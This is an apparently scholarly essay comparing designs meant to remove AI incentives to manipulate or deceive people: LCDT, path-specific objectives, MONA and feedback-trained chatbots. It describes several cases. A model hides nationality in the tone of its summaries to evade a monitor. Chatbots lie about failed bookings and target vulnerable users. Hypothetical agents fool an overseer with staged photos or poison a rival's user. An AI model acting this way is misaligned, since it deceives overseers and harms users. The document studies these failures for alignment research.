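Collman answered Hubinger's question with the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space. Collman's more general objection was that an LCDT agent will accept an arbitrarily bad result that comes about through other agents to get even the slightest gain that doesn't depend on them.

In an invented hospital case, an AI gets 1 if a patient recovers and 0.001 if it saves electricity by switching off a bedside alarm. The alarm helps only by bringing a nurse. The patient recovers with probability 0.9 if the alarm is on and 0.2 if it is off. An LCDT agent with a 99% prior on leaving the alarm on expects recovery with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.893 whichever it chooses. It therefore values switching the alarm off at 0.894 and leaving it on at 0.893. Despite its high prior on leaving the alarm on, the agent switches it off, and the patient's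 real chance of recovery falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

The distortion is limited, because LCDT cuts the agent's causal links to other agents' decisions but not to their bodies. If an AI that drives a car values a pedestrian's health, it still knows that the car can injure them, because no decision lies between the car and the injury. It would brake, but it would see no point in sounding the horn, since the horn works by influencing what the pedestrian decides to do.

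Even the appeal of self-deletion depends on how the diagram is drawn. Collman pointed out that deletion looks attractive if an arrow runs directly from "delete yourself" to the available memory. If the arrow runs first to the memory used by the agent's future self, and the diagram counts that memory as part of an agent, deletion seems to free no memory.

Hubinger's answer was that developers would see such behaviour in training and correct it. Later in 2021, Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) outlined a wider plan for training safe AI that relies on the same idea. One commenter, leogao, explained that it might work because, if a model isn't trying to deceive you, a bad goal can escape notice only by luck, which is much harder than doing so on purpose.

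The hospital example shows why Collman couldn't see how such corrections would lead to an acceptable agent. The developers find the alarm off and fix this by adding a direct reward of 0.01 for leaving it on. They then find that the AI has stopped labelling medicine bottles, because labels help only through the people who read them, so they add a reward for labels. With each correction, the developers add the value of one human response to the goal by hand. They must work out every way people's responses matter, which is much of what they wanted the AI to do. Collman also suspected that the agent could be dangerous during training, before anyone had corrected it.

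Hubinger's preferred goal, matching HCH's output, avoids this endless list. His defence is therefore good for that goal but weak for an AI that runs a hospital.

### The agent's own future decisions

The cuts also distort how the agent sees its own future, since LCDT treats its later decisions like those of any other agent. Byrnes thought this might damage its ability to think. Hard thinking takes many steps, such as looking things up and trying one approach after another. If the agent's prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't gather background knowledge. If its prior is that it will carry on much as it does now, it goes back to making long-term plans.

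The second half of this may be too generous to LCDT. Suppose an agent can guess an answer and be right with probability 0.6, or first look it up, with a penalty of 0.05, and be right with probability 0.95. A CDT agent looks it up, because 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 is more than 0.6. Looking it up helps only by changing the agent's later answer, and an LCDT agent ignores that effect. If its prior probability of looking things up is s, it expects to be right with probability 0.6 + 0.35s whether or not it looks, so for any s it guesses and avoids the penalty. A suitable prior can make it worthwhile to start a factory that a later self will finish, since the factory is there whatever anyone decides, but no prior can make it worthwhile to learn something that only a later decision will use.

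Shimi conceded that this is a problem if people want an LCDT agent to solve long-term problems directly, and again said simulation was the better use. Holtman expected a "hugely impaired planning ability" in ordinary tasks with many steps, with how severe it is depending partly on the prior.

In another of Holtman's examples, the agent fails to foresee that people will learn about it. A robot footballer takes repeated shots against a human goalkeeper, who picks a side before each shot and remembers the earlier ones. If the goalkeeper currently runs left 70% of the time, a CDT robot that can score equally well on either side might still mix its shots, because it predicts that the goalkeeper will notice a pattern. An LCDT robot assumes that its current shot won't affect the goalkeeper's later choices, so it shoots right and has no reason to stay unpredictable. It can still react once the goalkeeper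 has changed sides, because by then its earlier shots are part of the known past.

### People as cells and signals

The discussion so far has assumed that the diagram marks the right nodes as agents. But if the agent models a person as cells and signals, the diagram has no agent node for that person, and LCDT has no link to cut. The commenter who raised this problem gave a similar example in which the agent might believe that it can never influence its future self, yet find that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor brings about what it wants.

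Descriptions of a person as an agent and as a physical system can both be accurate. In the earlier example, a porter opens a door with probability 0.95 if a robot asks. If the robot models the porter as an agent, LCDT cuts the link from the request to the porter's decision. The robot could instead model the physical process, in which sound reaches an ear, nerves fire, muscles contract and the door opens, again with probability 0.95. It can't reject either description as false, but only the first stops it from manipulating the porter.

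Shimi's answer was that a model which breaks a person down into cells should keep track of having done so, and should go on treating the person as beyond its influence. One could require the agent to respect a tag that appears at any level of description. But a system that gains from influencing people would then also gain from descriptions in which no person appears.

It is also unclear where the cut should fall in a detailed model of a body. If it falls at the skin, the agent can't manipulate anyone by speech or touch, but it also believes it can't burn anyone. If it falls at the brain cells that determine a choice, the agent still knows it can burn people, but somebody has to identify those cells. Tagging generously, as Shimi and Hubinger suggested, makes Collman's dilemma worse, since each new tag marks another decision whose options the agent's actions may change.

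By November 2021, Hubinger too regarded the concept of an agent as LCDT's weak point. Writing as evhub, Hubinger said that the rule requires too much extra information because it has to specify what an agent is, which matters because training tends to find simple solutions first. Hubinger valued LCDT as proof that an optimiser could imitate something without any motive to deceive, but doubted that the final solution would look much like it. A more promising approach might need only a firm boundary between the AI's own outputs and the rest of the world, and a goal defined only over those outputs.

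Collman asked in reply whether LCDT worked even as a proof, given the unsolved problem of agents inside its simulations. Collman granted that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

### A safe rule inside an unsafe system

LCDT is a short calculation that takes a causal diagram, a list of actions, a utility and a set of tags, and returns an action. An LCDT agent also includes whatever produced the diagram and the tags. Shimi and Hubinger's arguments about deception cover only the calculation.

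This matters because the calculation contributes little of the agent's ability. To predict what HCH would say about a bridge, a system needs a model of people, engineering and argument. If somebody supplies that model ready-made, LCDT only reports its answer, and any danger lies in how the model was made. If the system has to learn the model, the powerful search happens during learning, which doesn't follow LCDT. Learning could hardly follow LCDT, since an agent that sees no point in influencing its later self would see no point in studying. Collman had asked Hubinger a similar question, whether LCDT's decisions do any significant optimising.

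A learner can also undermine the rule unintentionally. Suppose developers reward a robot for getting through doors. If its diagram tags the porter as an agent and its prior on asking is low, the robot forces the lock, which is worth 0.7 after accounting for the damage. If the diagram wrongly describes the porter as a kind of motion sensor, the robot asks and gets 0.95, so training favours the wrong diagram. Tests of the diagram's accuracy won't catch the error, because the supposed sensor responds to requests exactly as often as the porter does. A robot that has lost the agent tag will ask politely, but it will also lie to the porter when lying works better. Training the system only to match a person's output avoids this particular pressure, because the system then gets no reward from people's responses.

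Hubinger deliberately separated the question of what kind of model to aim for from the question of how to get it. The plan in his post has four main steps. Researchers first describe a simple class of agents that are capable but never deceptive, for which LCDT served as an example. They then find a way to check whether a model belongs to the class, which has to work only on models that aren't already deceptive. Next, they find a training method that keeps a model in the class. Finally, they apply the check very early, before the model can deceive anyone, and continue training from there.

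Hubinger guessed that the check would be the hardest step, and told a commenter that preventing training from producing a scheming model was where "all the action is". Simply training a system to imitate someone wouldn't be enough, because it would probably produce a model with some other goal that happened to make it behave like that person.

Anthony DiGiovanni found a gap in the third step. Hubinger had suggested that each model might use the checking tools to train the next. But the next model is more capable and may already be able to deceive, and the tools aren't guaranteed to work on deceptive models. Researchers would first need another way to show that the model was honest, and DiGiovanni asked why, if they had one, they would still need the check.

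### Would the agent reject the cuts?

Byrnes doubted that a capable agent would leave the cuts in place. Shimi had described the diagram as something the agent draws from its knowledge and then edits, but Byrnes thought causality was part of that knowledge. On this view, an agent that can reason well enough to build a causal model should also infer that each removed link belongs in it.

Hubinger answered that the agent would know this but would see no benefit in acting on it, as with any other self-modification. Shimi added that the knowledge needed to spot the false cuts isn't in the edited diagram, so the agent can't use it while deciding.

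Another commenter described how an agent could accept the cuts and still get around them. The agent might notice that when similar agents did X, people did Y in 90% of cases, and so value X at 0.9 times the value of Y, while still believing that it can't influence anyone. The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Many people take only that box, though their choice can't change what is inside. Shimi replied that an agent reasoning like this isn't using LCDT, which removes the connection before the decision.

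These replies work for a program that copies its model, deletes some links from the copy and calculates with the result. They are much weaker for a neural network that has only learned to behave as if it did this. Such a network may have no separate copy to edit and no distinct editing step. Further training can also change how the network decides without the network choosing to change, and Hubinger's argument rules out only changes that the agent chooses.

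One can also read the cuts as part of what the agent wants rather than what it believes. A chess player who refuses to consult a computer during a game doesn't think computers play badly. Similarly, an agent might want good results but attach no value to getting them through people. New facts wouldn't change that, so Byrnes's objection would lose its force.

Besides disregarding results that come through people, LCDT replaces people's real responses with imagined ones and plans around them. For example, a delivery robot with a high prior on asking stands silently in front of a porter who is waiting to be asked. If this behavior expresses what the robot wants, it wants to do well in an imagined world where the porter opens the door anyway. The robot could keep that goal whatever it learned about porters, and it would still not get through the door.

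## The case for a fixed distribution with fewer links cut

Many of LCDT's problems come from cutting more links than it needs to. One response is to keep the fixed prior but cut fewer links, so that the agent treats a person as fixed for some purposes and responsive for others.

### Choosing the prior

The smallest repair changes only the fixed prior and leaves the cuts where they are. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes much the same averaging for any variable that an AI should disregard. This averaging replaces the variable's probability given the action with its probability given only the background evidence. Somebody still has to choose a distribution that doesn't depend on the action.

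A random prior gives every available action the same probability. It can't change with the agent's record, so an agent that has often skipped review doesn't come to expect that it always will. But the result depends on how someone lists the actions. Suppose the delivery robot at the porter's door can ask, wait or force the lock. It gives asking a probability of one third and expects the porter to open the door with probability 0.32. Forcing the lock is worth 0.7, so the robot forces it. If the list instead distinguishes six ways of phrasing the request, asking gets six eighths of the probability, although nothing about the porter has changed. The robot then expects the door to open with probability 0.71 and doesn't force the lock.

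*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalises an idea of Chris Olah's that requires the prior to match what the agent actually does. In its main example, an AI can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (which leads to the button being pressed), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If the button is not pressed, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button is pressed, its utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself, and 0 for making paperclips.

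If the AI is sure it will shut down, it expects no press and would rather make paperclips, but if it is sure it will make 10 paperclips, it expects a press and would rather shut down. The only stable behaviour is to do each half the time. The AI then puts the chance of a press at one half and values both actions at 5, against 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it, so it leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is always 0, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down and somebody does when it makes paperclips.

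Holtman suggested letting the prior take account of earlier events. A comment on Taylor's post describes a related goal, an agent that notices signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage but doesn't try to influence the button. LCDT already allows this when the signs have nothing to do with the agent, because its formula keeps the human's responses to everything other than the agent. A prior that uses earlier events extends this to people's responses to the agent's own habits. An AI that sends its editor a report every Friday can then plan for the editor to spend Friday afternoon reading it.

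An agent that knows its own habits better can also be less safe. Suppose an AI watches a hospital pump. It pages a nurse in only 1% of the moments when it could, but in 95% of those with a dangerous reading. A nurse comes only when paged, and a visit is worth 1. The AI can also stop the pump itself, which is worth 0.6. Now the reading is dangerous. If the AI's prior ignores the reading, it expects a nurse with probability 0.01 and stops the pump. If its prior uses the reading, it expects a nurse with probability 0.95 whatever it does, so it leaves the pump running. If paging takes any effort, it also doesn't page, so no nurse comes.

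Designers could avoid the prior by replacing the human with a fixed distribution that depends on nothing. This is easy to build and inspect, but it discards too much. The recommender that expected fewer clicks on working days would expect the same number every day. An agent would also lose its reason to defer to a reviewer who checks every act unasked, because it would expect the reviewer's verdicts to be unrelated to whether the act is good.

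### Cutting fewer people or fewer steps

Other repairs restore some of the links. Holtman had pointed out that an LCDT agent doesn't respond to a reward that a human hands out. Holtman considered tagging bystanders as agents, but not the source of the reward.

Suppose a supervisor gives a robot a reward of 1 for a clean hall. Visitors keep the hall dirty, and the robot could drive them away by announcing a gas leak. If the visitors are tagged as agents, the robot sees no point in the announcement. It still works for the supervisor's reward, because that link remains. But suppose cleaning takes effort worth 0.3, while staging a photograph takes only 0.05 and fools the supervisor 90% of the time. Cleaning is then worth 0.7 and the photograph 0.85, so the robot sends the photograph. Selective tagging protects people the robot might harm in pursuit of the reward, but it gives up the protection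 against deceiving the overseer that Shimi and Hubinger designed LCDT to provide.

LCDT[N] cuts a path only after it has passed through N other decisions, so LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT. Under LCDT[1], the adviser in the two-door example again gains 0.72 by telling the truth, because its advice reaches the prize through a single decision by the user. The hostile adviser likewise gains 0.72 by lying. LCDT[1] still blocks longer schemes, such as misleading an editor so that the editor's readers panic. It also blocks clarifying questions, which help only through the user's reply and then the AI's own later answer. LCDT[2] would restore those questions, but it would also let the AI mislead the readers.

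N doesn't separate help from manipulation, because deceiving an overseer usually takes only one human decision, while much useful cooperation takes several. Any N above zero also weakens the protection against self-modification, as Shimi and Hubinger found for LCDT[1].

The number of decisions also depends on the diagram. A diagram could show a user who reads a message and then picks a door as making one decision or two, and LCDT[1] allows the advice only if it shows one. In the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), Holtman made the general point that the number of nodes on a path reflects how much detail the modeller chose and has no bearing on the real world.

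### Computing approval without the human

If an agent's score depends on a human's approval, developers could instead compute that approval with a frozen, untagged model trained on past ratings. The agent would then have a reason to give good answers and no human to manipulate.

Taking the human off the path matters because softer measures don't remove the incentive to manipulate. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers giving the human a second AI that points out errors and warns of manipulation. This makes manipulation harder, but human preferences still lie on the path from the first AI's behaviour to its feedback, so the first AI still gains by influencing them. A frozen model's judgments can't change, but the agent can exploit any mistake in the model, and no person is there to notice.

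*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method that keeps the approver responsive but cuts the agent's credit for later rewards. The method trains the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes the approver's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Using the incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues, the paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval but not any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by misleading the approver, but not by setting up a trick that raises its reward only several steps later.

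In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality without mentioning it. It described identical finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. Under MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

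The team then automated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and using the result to score the rewriting. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the action brings about. Replacing a person with something fixed doesn't help if the replacement can still carry the unwanted influence.

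### Protecting a variable instead of a person

LCDT and the repairs so far specify which decisions the agent may influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead ask designers to divide the state of the world into a protected part, which they call "delicate", and an ordinary part. For example, the designers of a recommender system might protect users' preferences but not bandwidth or users' loyalty to the service.

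A variable is delicate if deliberate action on it can easily do harm and designers can't simply reward the agent for producing the right values. The designers may be unable to rank the possible values, as with political beliefs, or may not trust themselves to describe a ranking. The reward may be illegal, since deliberately moving a market price can count as manipulation. The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law whatever the political consequences.

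The agent scores each action with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that travel along permitted causal paths:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action. Z_ā is the value the protected state would have under the default, and U is the utility when the agent takes a but the protected state has that value. The agent first works out how the protected state would develop under the default. It then predicts how each action would affect everything else while the protected state follows that course, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

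Suppose a recommender can show one of two articles. Article A gives the reader 2 units of pleasure now and 5 later, because it changes the reader's tastes. Article B gives 4 units now and doesn't change the reader's tastes. The default leaves tastes as they are.

| Rule | Article A | Article B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | 7 | 4 | A |
| Path-specific, tastes protected | 2 | 4 | B |
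| LCDT, reader's reaction tagged, even prior | 5.5 | 5.5 | None |

The path-specific agent does not count the 5 that comes from changing the reader, but it still counts the difference in how much the articles please the reader as the reader already is. An LCDT agent counts neither if its utility depends on a reaction that the diagram labels as the reader's decision.

Holding the protected state at its default value amounts to deleting every arrow into it from the agent's present and later actions, and from the ordinary state at those times. The arrows from the ordinary state have to go too, since an agent could otherwise change people's tastes indirectly, for instance by keeping them online longer. No directed path then runs from the action to the protected state, so by the result of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no instrumental incentive to control that state.

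The agent still responds to the actual value of the protected state. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent assumes that the person will stay there whatever it does, so it sees no benefit in pushing them and takes the long way. If it pushes them by accident, because one action in ten is random, it takes the short way afterwards. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 under a corrected score that subtracts 11 for each push. The ordinary agent's corrected score is −1.

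LCDT gives no such protection, because a person's position is not a decision. An LCDT agent that expects to take either route next with equal probability values barging at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so it barges.

The path-specific agent is also better at planning its own work. It assumes that its later self will follow its current policy and respond to whatever it has learned by then. If it can look up an answer before giving it, it therefore sees value in doing so, which an LCDT agent would not.

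### Estimating the natural distribution

The protected state's natural distribution is the distribution of values it would have taken under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates how the protected state would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. If designers can't simulate the whole system that well, they can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how the protected state tends to change by itself. The crudest way is to hold the state at its current value, which works if designers can measure it and don't expect it to change much.

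Suppose a reader's interest in gardening is 40 out of 100 in March. The last method keeps it at 40. A state baseline might raise it to 45 by May because many readers take up gardening in spring. A policy baseline might simulate two months of randomly chosen articles and arrive at 43. Under any method, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns. If designers use the values that the agent's real actions would produce, they recover the ordinary objective.

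Several older designs are special cases. Rewarding an agent according to a frozen model of a user's preferences amounts to the third method. Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* applies a related idea to an agent that is still learning its goal. The agent can either wait for a human to confirm which of two goals is right or pick one at random. It counts as uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts outside its control, so it may learn from the human's answer but not from its own random pick.

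In the article example, the choice of default doesn't change which article wins. If the default were article A, both articles would get credit for the changed tastes, scoring 7 and 9, and B would still win by 2. The default matters when the value of an action depends on the protected state. For example, an article on advanced pruning might please keen gardeners and bore everyone else, so a recommender that assumes an interest of 45 may show it when one that assumes 40 would not.

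### What no experiment can show

To score article A, the agent has to know how much the article would please a reader whose tastes had developed as if the recommender had shown something else. No such reader exists, because showing the article changes the reader's tastes.

Experiments can sometimes measure an effect that takes a single step, but they generally can't measure one that takes several, as Farquhar and colleagues explain with a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The difficulty arises when the action changes a variable that affects the utility along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Suppose an article makes people spend longer on the site. The extra time leads directly to more clicks, which count, but it also changes their tastes, which leads to further clicks that don't count. The calculation requires time on the site to take its new value for the direct clicks and its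 default value for the effect on tastes, and no trial can produce both in the same person at once, however many people take part.

In a simulation, a programmer can compute the effect by running the simulation under both actions with the same random draws and combining the results. Outside a simulation, designers have to make assumptions about how people would have behaved in cases that never occur.

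Armstrong and Gorman show how much can depend on those assumptions. They start with a trick that mobile games use to sell expensive items. The game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries such an item, and the new player loses, concludes the item made the difference and buys it. To prevent this, designers might protect the player's ranking of the items, so that the AI predicts purchases as if the ranking hadn't changed.

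Suppose a longsword and a showy mace are equally useful, but the mace is more expensive. Losing to a mace makes a player rank maces higher and also teaches the player how to fight with one. Players who lose to a sword then spend 5, and players who lose to a mace spend 20. In one model, the change in ranking causes the extra spending. With the ranking held fixed, this model predicts 5 in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by making players lose to maces. In another model, the new skill causes the extra spending. This model still predicts 20 after a loss to a mace, so the AI keeps manipulating players even though the ranking is held fixed. Both models fit every real player, because the ranking and the skill always change together. The same problem arose with the burnt kite, where the LCDT agent's choice depended on a case that never happens.

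A developer of the method replied in the discussion that the absence of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. The team had started using the term "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable that designers had protected.

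Holtman was more favourable. In his example, a site suggests five posts in turn and a visitor leaves at the first one they don't click. Visitors click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, but clicking it changes their opinion of pandas so much that they click all the later ones. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2. An agent that assumes opinions don't change expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats.

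Holtman's answer for the game was to hold the player's skill fixed as well. One can keep finding and fixing such variables, but each one fixed makes the agent less able to sell anything. Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be easier in practice.

He also doubted that real recommenders could easily learn what people's original opinions were. A site could learn from the first post each user sees, before any other post has influenced them, but it would have to ignore most of its data.

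### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. In it, a population of small neural networks spread over 20 environments recommends ten types of article to ten types of user. At each of 2,000 steps, a network makes ten recommendations and learns from the clicks. Users who click become more loyal, which makes their type more likely to appear again, and every type of user grows slightly more interested in whatever it sees. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

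This selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. The researchers protected tastes but not loyalty, since they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service. They changed the score used to select which networks survive, so that it measured performance as if users' tastes had followed their natural distribution. They tried all three ways of estimating that distribution, with uniformly random recommendations as the policy baseline. They compared the results with those of networks with an unchanged score, networks that recommended at random, and networks under "context swapping", the remedy from 2020, which moves networks to different environments at each step so that they benefit less from the tastes they have shaped. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

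All three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in tastes by a similar amount, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift grew.

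But tastes kept drifting under every method. Even random recommendations moved them, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which speeds up the drift whether or not anything rewards it. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that removing the incentive removes the part of the drift that the incentive caused. How large that part is on a real site depends on how real tastes change, which the simulation assumes.

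### Harm without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues call a protected variable stable if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. Their method is safe only for stable variables. They compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, making people type "Delete my repo" before they erase their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder.

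The researchers suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since they withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe how a recommender that optimises only for interest could radicalise people without having an incentive to, if the articles they find most interesting also happen to radicalise them. Nobody knows how to prove that a variable is stable, though one example is enough to show that it isn't.

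Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, likewise warn that a recommender that can't reason about manipulation may still shift its users in systematically undesirable ways. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the term "impact incentive" for any such predictable effect of an agent on a variable, whether or not the agent gains from it.

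Protecting a variable can even make harm more likely, because it removes the agent's reason to avoid harmful effects on that variable along with its reason to manipulate it. Suppose a recommender must choose between article B, which scores 4 for pleasing readers, and article C, which scores 3.9. B also makes readers anxious, which the utility function penalises by 10. A plain maximiser scores B at −6 and shows C. If the designers have also protected readers' mood, the path-specific agent assumes that mood will follow its default course whichever article it shows. The penalty then affects both scores equally, so the agent shows B.

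The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrast this with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing a variable. An agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while a path-specific agent merely doesn't try to cause it. Carroll and colleagues proposed an impact penalty based on how far people's preferences depart from the "natural" shifts they would undergo with a random recommender. This would penalise the radicalising articles, but also harmless changes that nobody had thought to list as safe.

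### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose a tutoring AI can give a pupil a lesson worth 6, entirely because the pupil will understand fractions afterwards. If the designers protect the pupil's understanding, the lesson scores 0 and the AI chooses a cartoon worth 0.1 instead. If they protect only the pupil's preferences, the lesson scores 6.

Leaving understanding unprotected allows some manipulation again. A false lesson that convinces the pupil they will fail without a paid course works through the pupil's beliefs, just as a true lesson does. If the AI profits by 8 from the sale, it prefers the false lesson. Similarly, a robot's request to the porter and a shout that the building is on fire both work by changing what the porter believes. Protecting only the porter's long-term preferences allows both, and preventing the shout by protecting the porter's beliefs also prevents the request.

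The path-specific objective therefore gives designers more choice than LCDT does about where to draw the line between help and manipulation, but they still have to make that choice. Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision. They also note that designers first need a causal diagram, though it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables, and that designers must be able to observe things like beliefs at least in part.

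Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that one can't set influence aside, because people form their preferences partly through using technology and an AI can't avoid shaping them. They propose limits on how far and how fast preferences may move from a baseline, and they treat the baseline as a moral choice that depends on the setting. For some systems the baseline may be doing as little as possible, but for an AI tutor it may be what a human tutor would do.

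A better baseline wouldn't give an agent with a path-specific objective a reason to teach. If the agent assumes that the pupil will understand as much as a human tutor would have taught them, it adds the same amount to the score of every option, including the cartoon. The same baseline does help under a limit of the kind that Kanwal and Tran propose. Suppose a good human tutor would raise a pupil's interest in mathematics by 6 points, and the AI's effect may differ from the baseline by at most 1. The AI could then raise that interest by 5 to 7 points. If the baseline were no teaching, it could raise it by at most 1.

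Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences already harm them, as in addiction. A path-specific agent faces the same difficulty. If its designers protect a smoker's cravings, it gets no credit for weakening them. If they leave the cravings unprotected so that it can help the smoker quit, an agent that earns money from cigarettes can strengthen them instead.

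## The case for letting the agent see its influence and limiting it by other means

Nobody can help a smoker quit without influencing the smoker. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues share Kanwal and Tran's expectation that most AI systems will shape what people want. They compare leaving this influence out of a model to hiding race or sex from a decision system in the hope of making it fair. On this view, an assistant should predict people's responses as well as it can, and its influence should be limited either through its reward or by having it ignore one narrow kind of influence.

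### Training on the user's approval

An agent that can see its influence can also exploit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn good ratings from their users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta, and gave it four jobs: talking with people about problems such as drinking or gambling, booking flights and restaurants, advising people who were unsure whether to try something risky, and answering political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and used the new version to produce the next conversations.

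Within a few rounds, the model behaved harmfully in every task. In the booking task, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that, so the model learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In another conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The model called this a clever plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

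An LCDT chatbot would have no reason to encourage the pharmacist, but also no reason to talk her out of it.

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sound advice. It could recognise them from notes that described them as gullible. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, it learned even faster when the only clue was their favourite colour, red for the vulnerable and blue for the rest. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to work out who was vulnerable as they talked. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others.

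Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm in conversations about personal problems. Having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared.

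When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Training on ratings had changed both its behaviour and its stated reasons, so reading those reasons would not reliably expose the manipulation.

No real person took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues admit that some details are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, for example, and risky choices don't reliably leave people happier. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would. The 2% result makes it less important that the average simulated user is realistic, since a few exploitable users are enough for training to produce manipulation.

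Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about facts and code. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-4o model had become too sycophantic, which Hudson attributes to optimising for user approval. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ordinary users can also abuse the feedback channel, because a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information through a model.

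*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on decisions about public policy, money and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people change their beliefs and behaviour. The distinction matters for targeting because a model that rarely manipulates may still seriously harm the few people it picks. How to detect such targeting was still a research question in November 2026, when *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addressed it.

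### Can one tell help from manipulation?

Penalising manipulation requires a definition of it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* defines an agent as having an incentive to manipulate a person if its best strategy influences what the person does in a way that lowers the person's utility. If the influence raises the person's utility, the agent has an incentive to cooperate.

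This definition separates gains from cooperation and gains from manipulation, which LCDT could only remove together. In the two-door example, telling the user the truth counts as cooperation and lying as manipulation, although both work through the same link.

The post illustrates the definition with the Vaccine Game. During a pandemic, two people each have an AI that can make two types of vaccine, and they want them in different proportions. The AIs have to learn these preferences from what people say. Both people tell everyone what they want, and the AIs then make the vaccines. One of the AIs can poison the other AI's user, who then says nothing. The victim's AI doesn't learn what to make, and its output may suit the poisoner better.

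The proposed remedy is to have each AI assume that all people want similar things. What the other person says is then useful evidence about what the AI's own user wants, and silencing them would lose that evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning is worth 0.3 to the AI. It uses the poison if the other person's statement is worth nothing to it, but prefers to listen if the shared assumption makes the statement worth 0.4.

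A commenter called this temporary at best, because further statements become less valuable as the AI learns what its own user wants. Once the next statement is worth only 0.1, the AI uses the poison again. Another commenter noted that an AI with many people around could listen to as many as it needed and poison the rest. The author accepted both points and suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer, for instance by treating preferences as changing over time.

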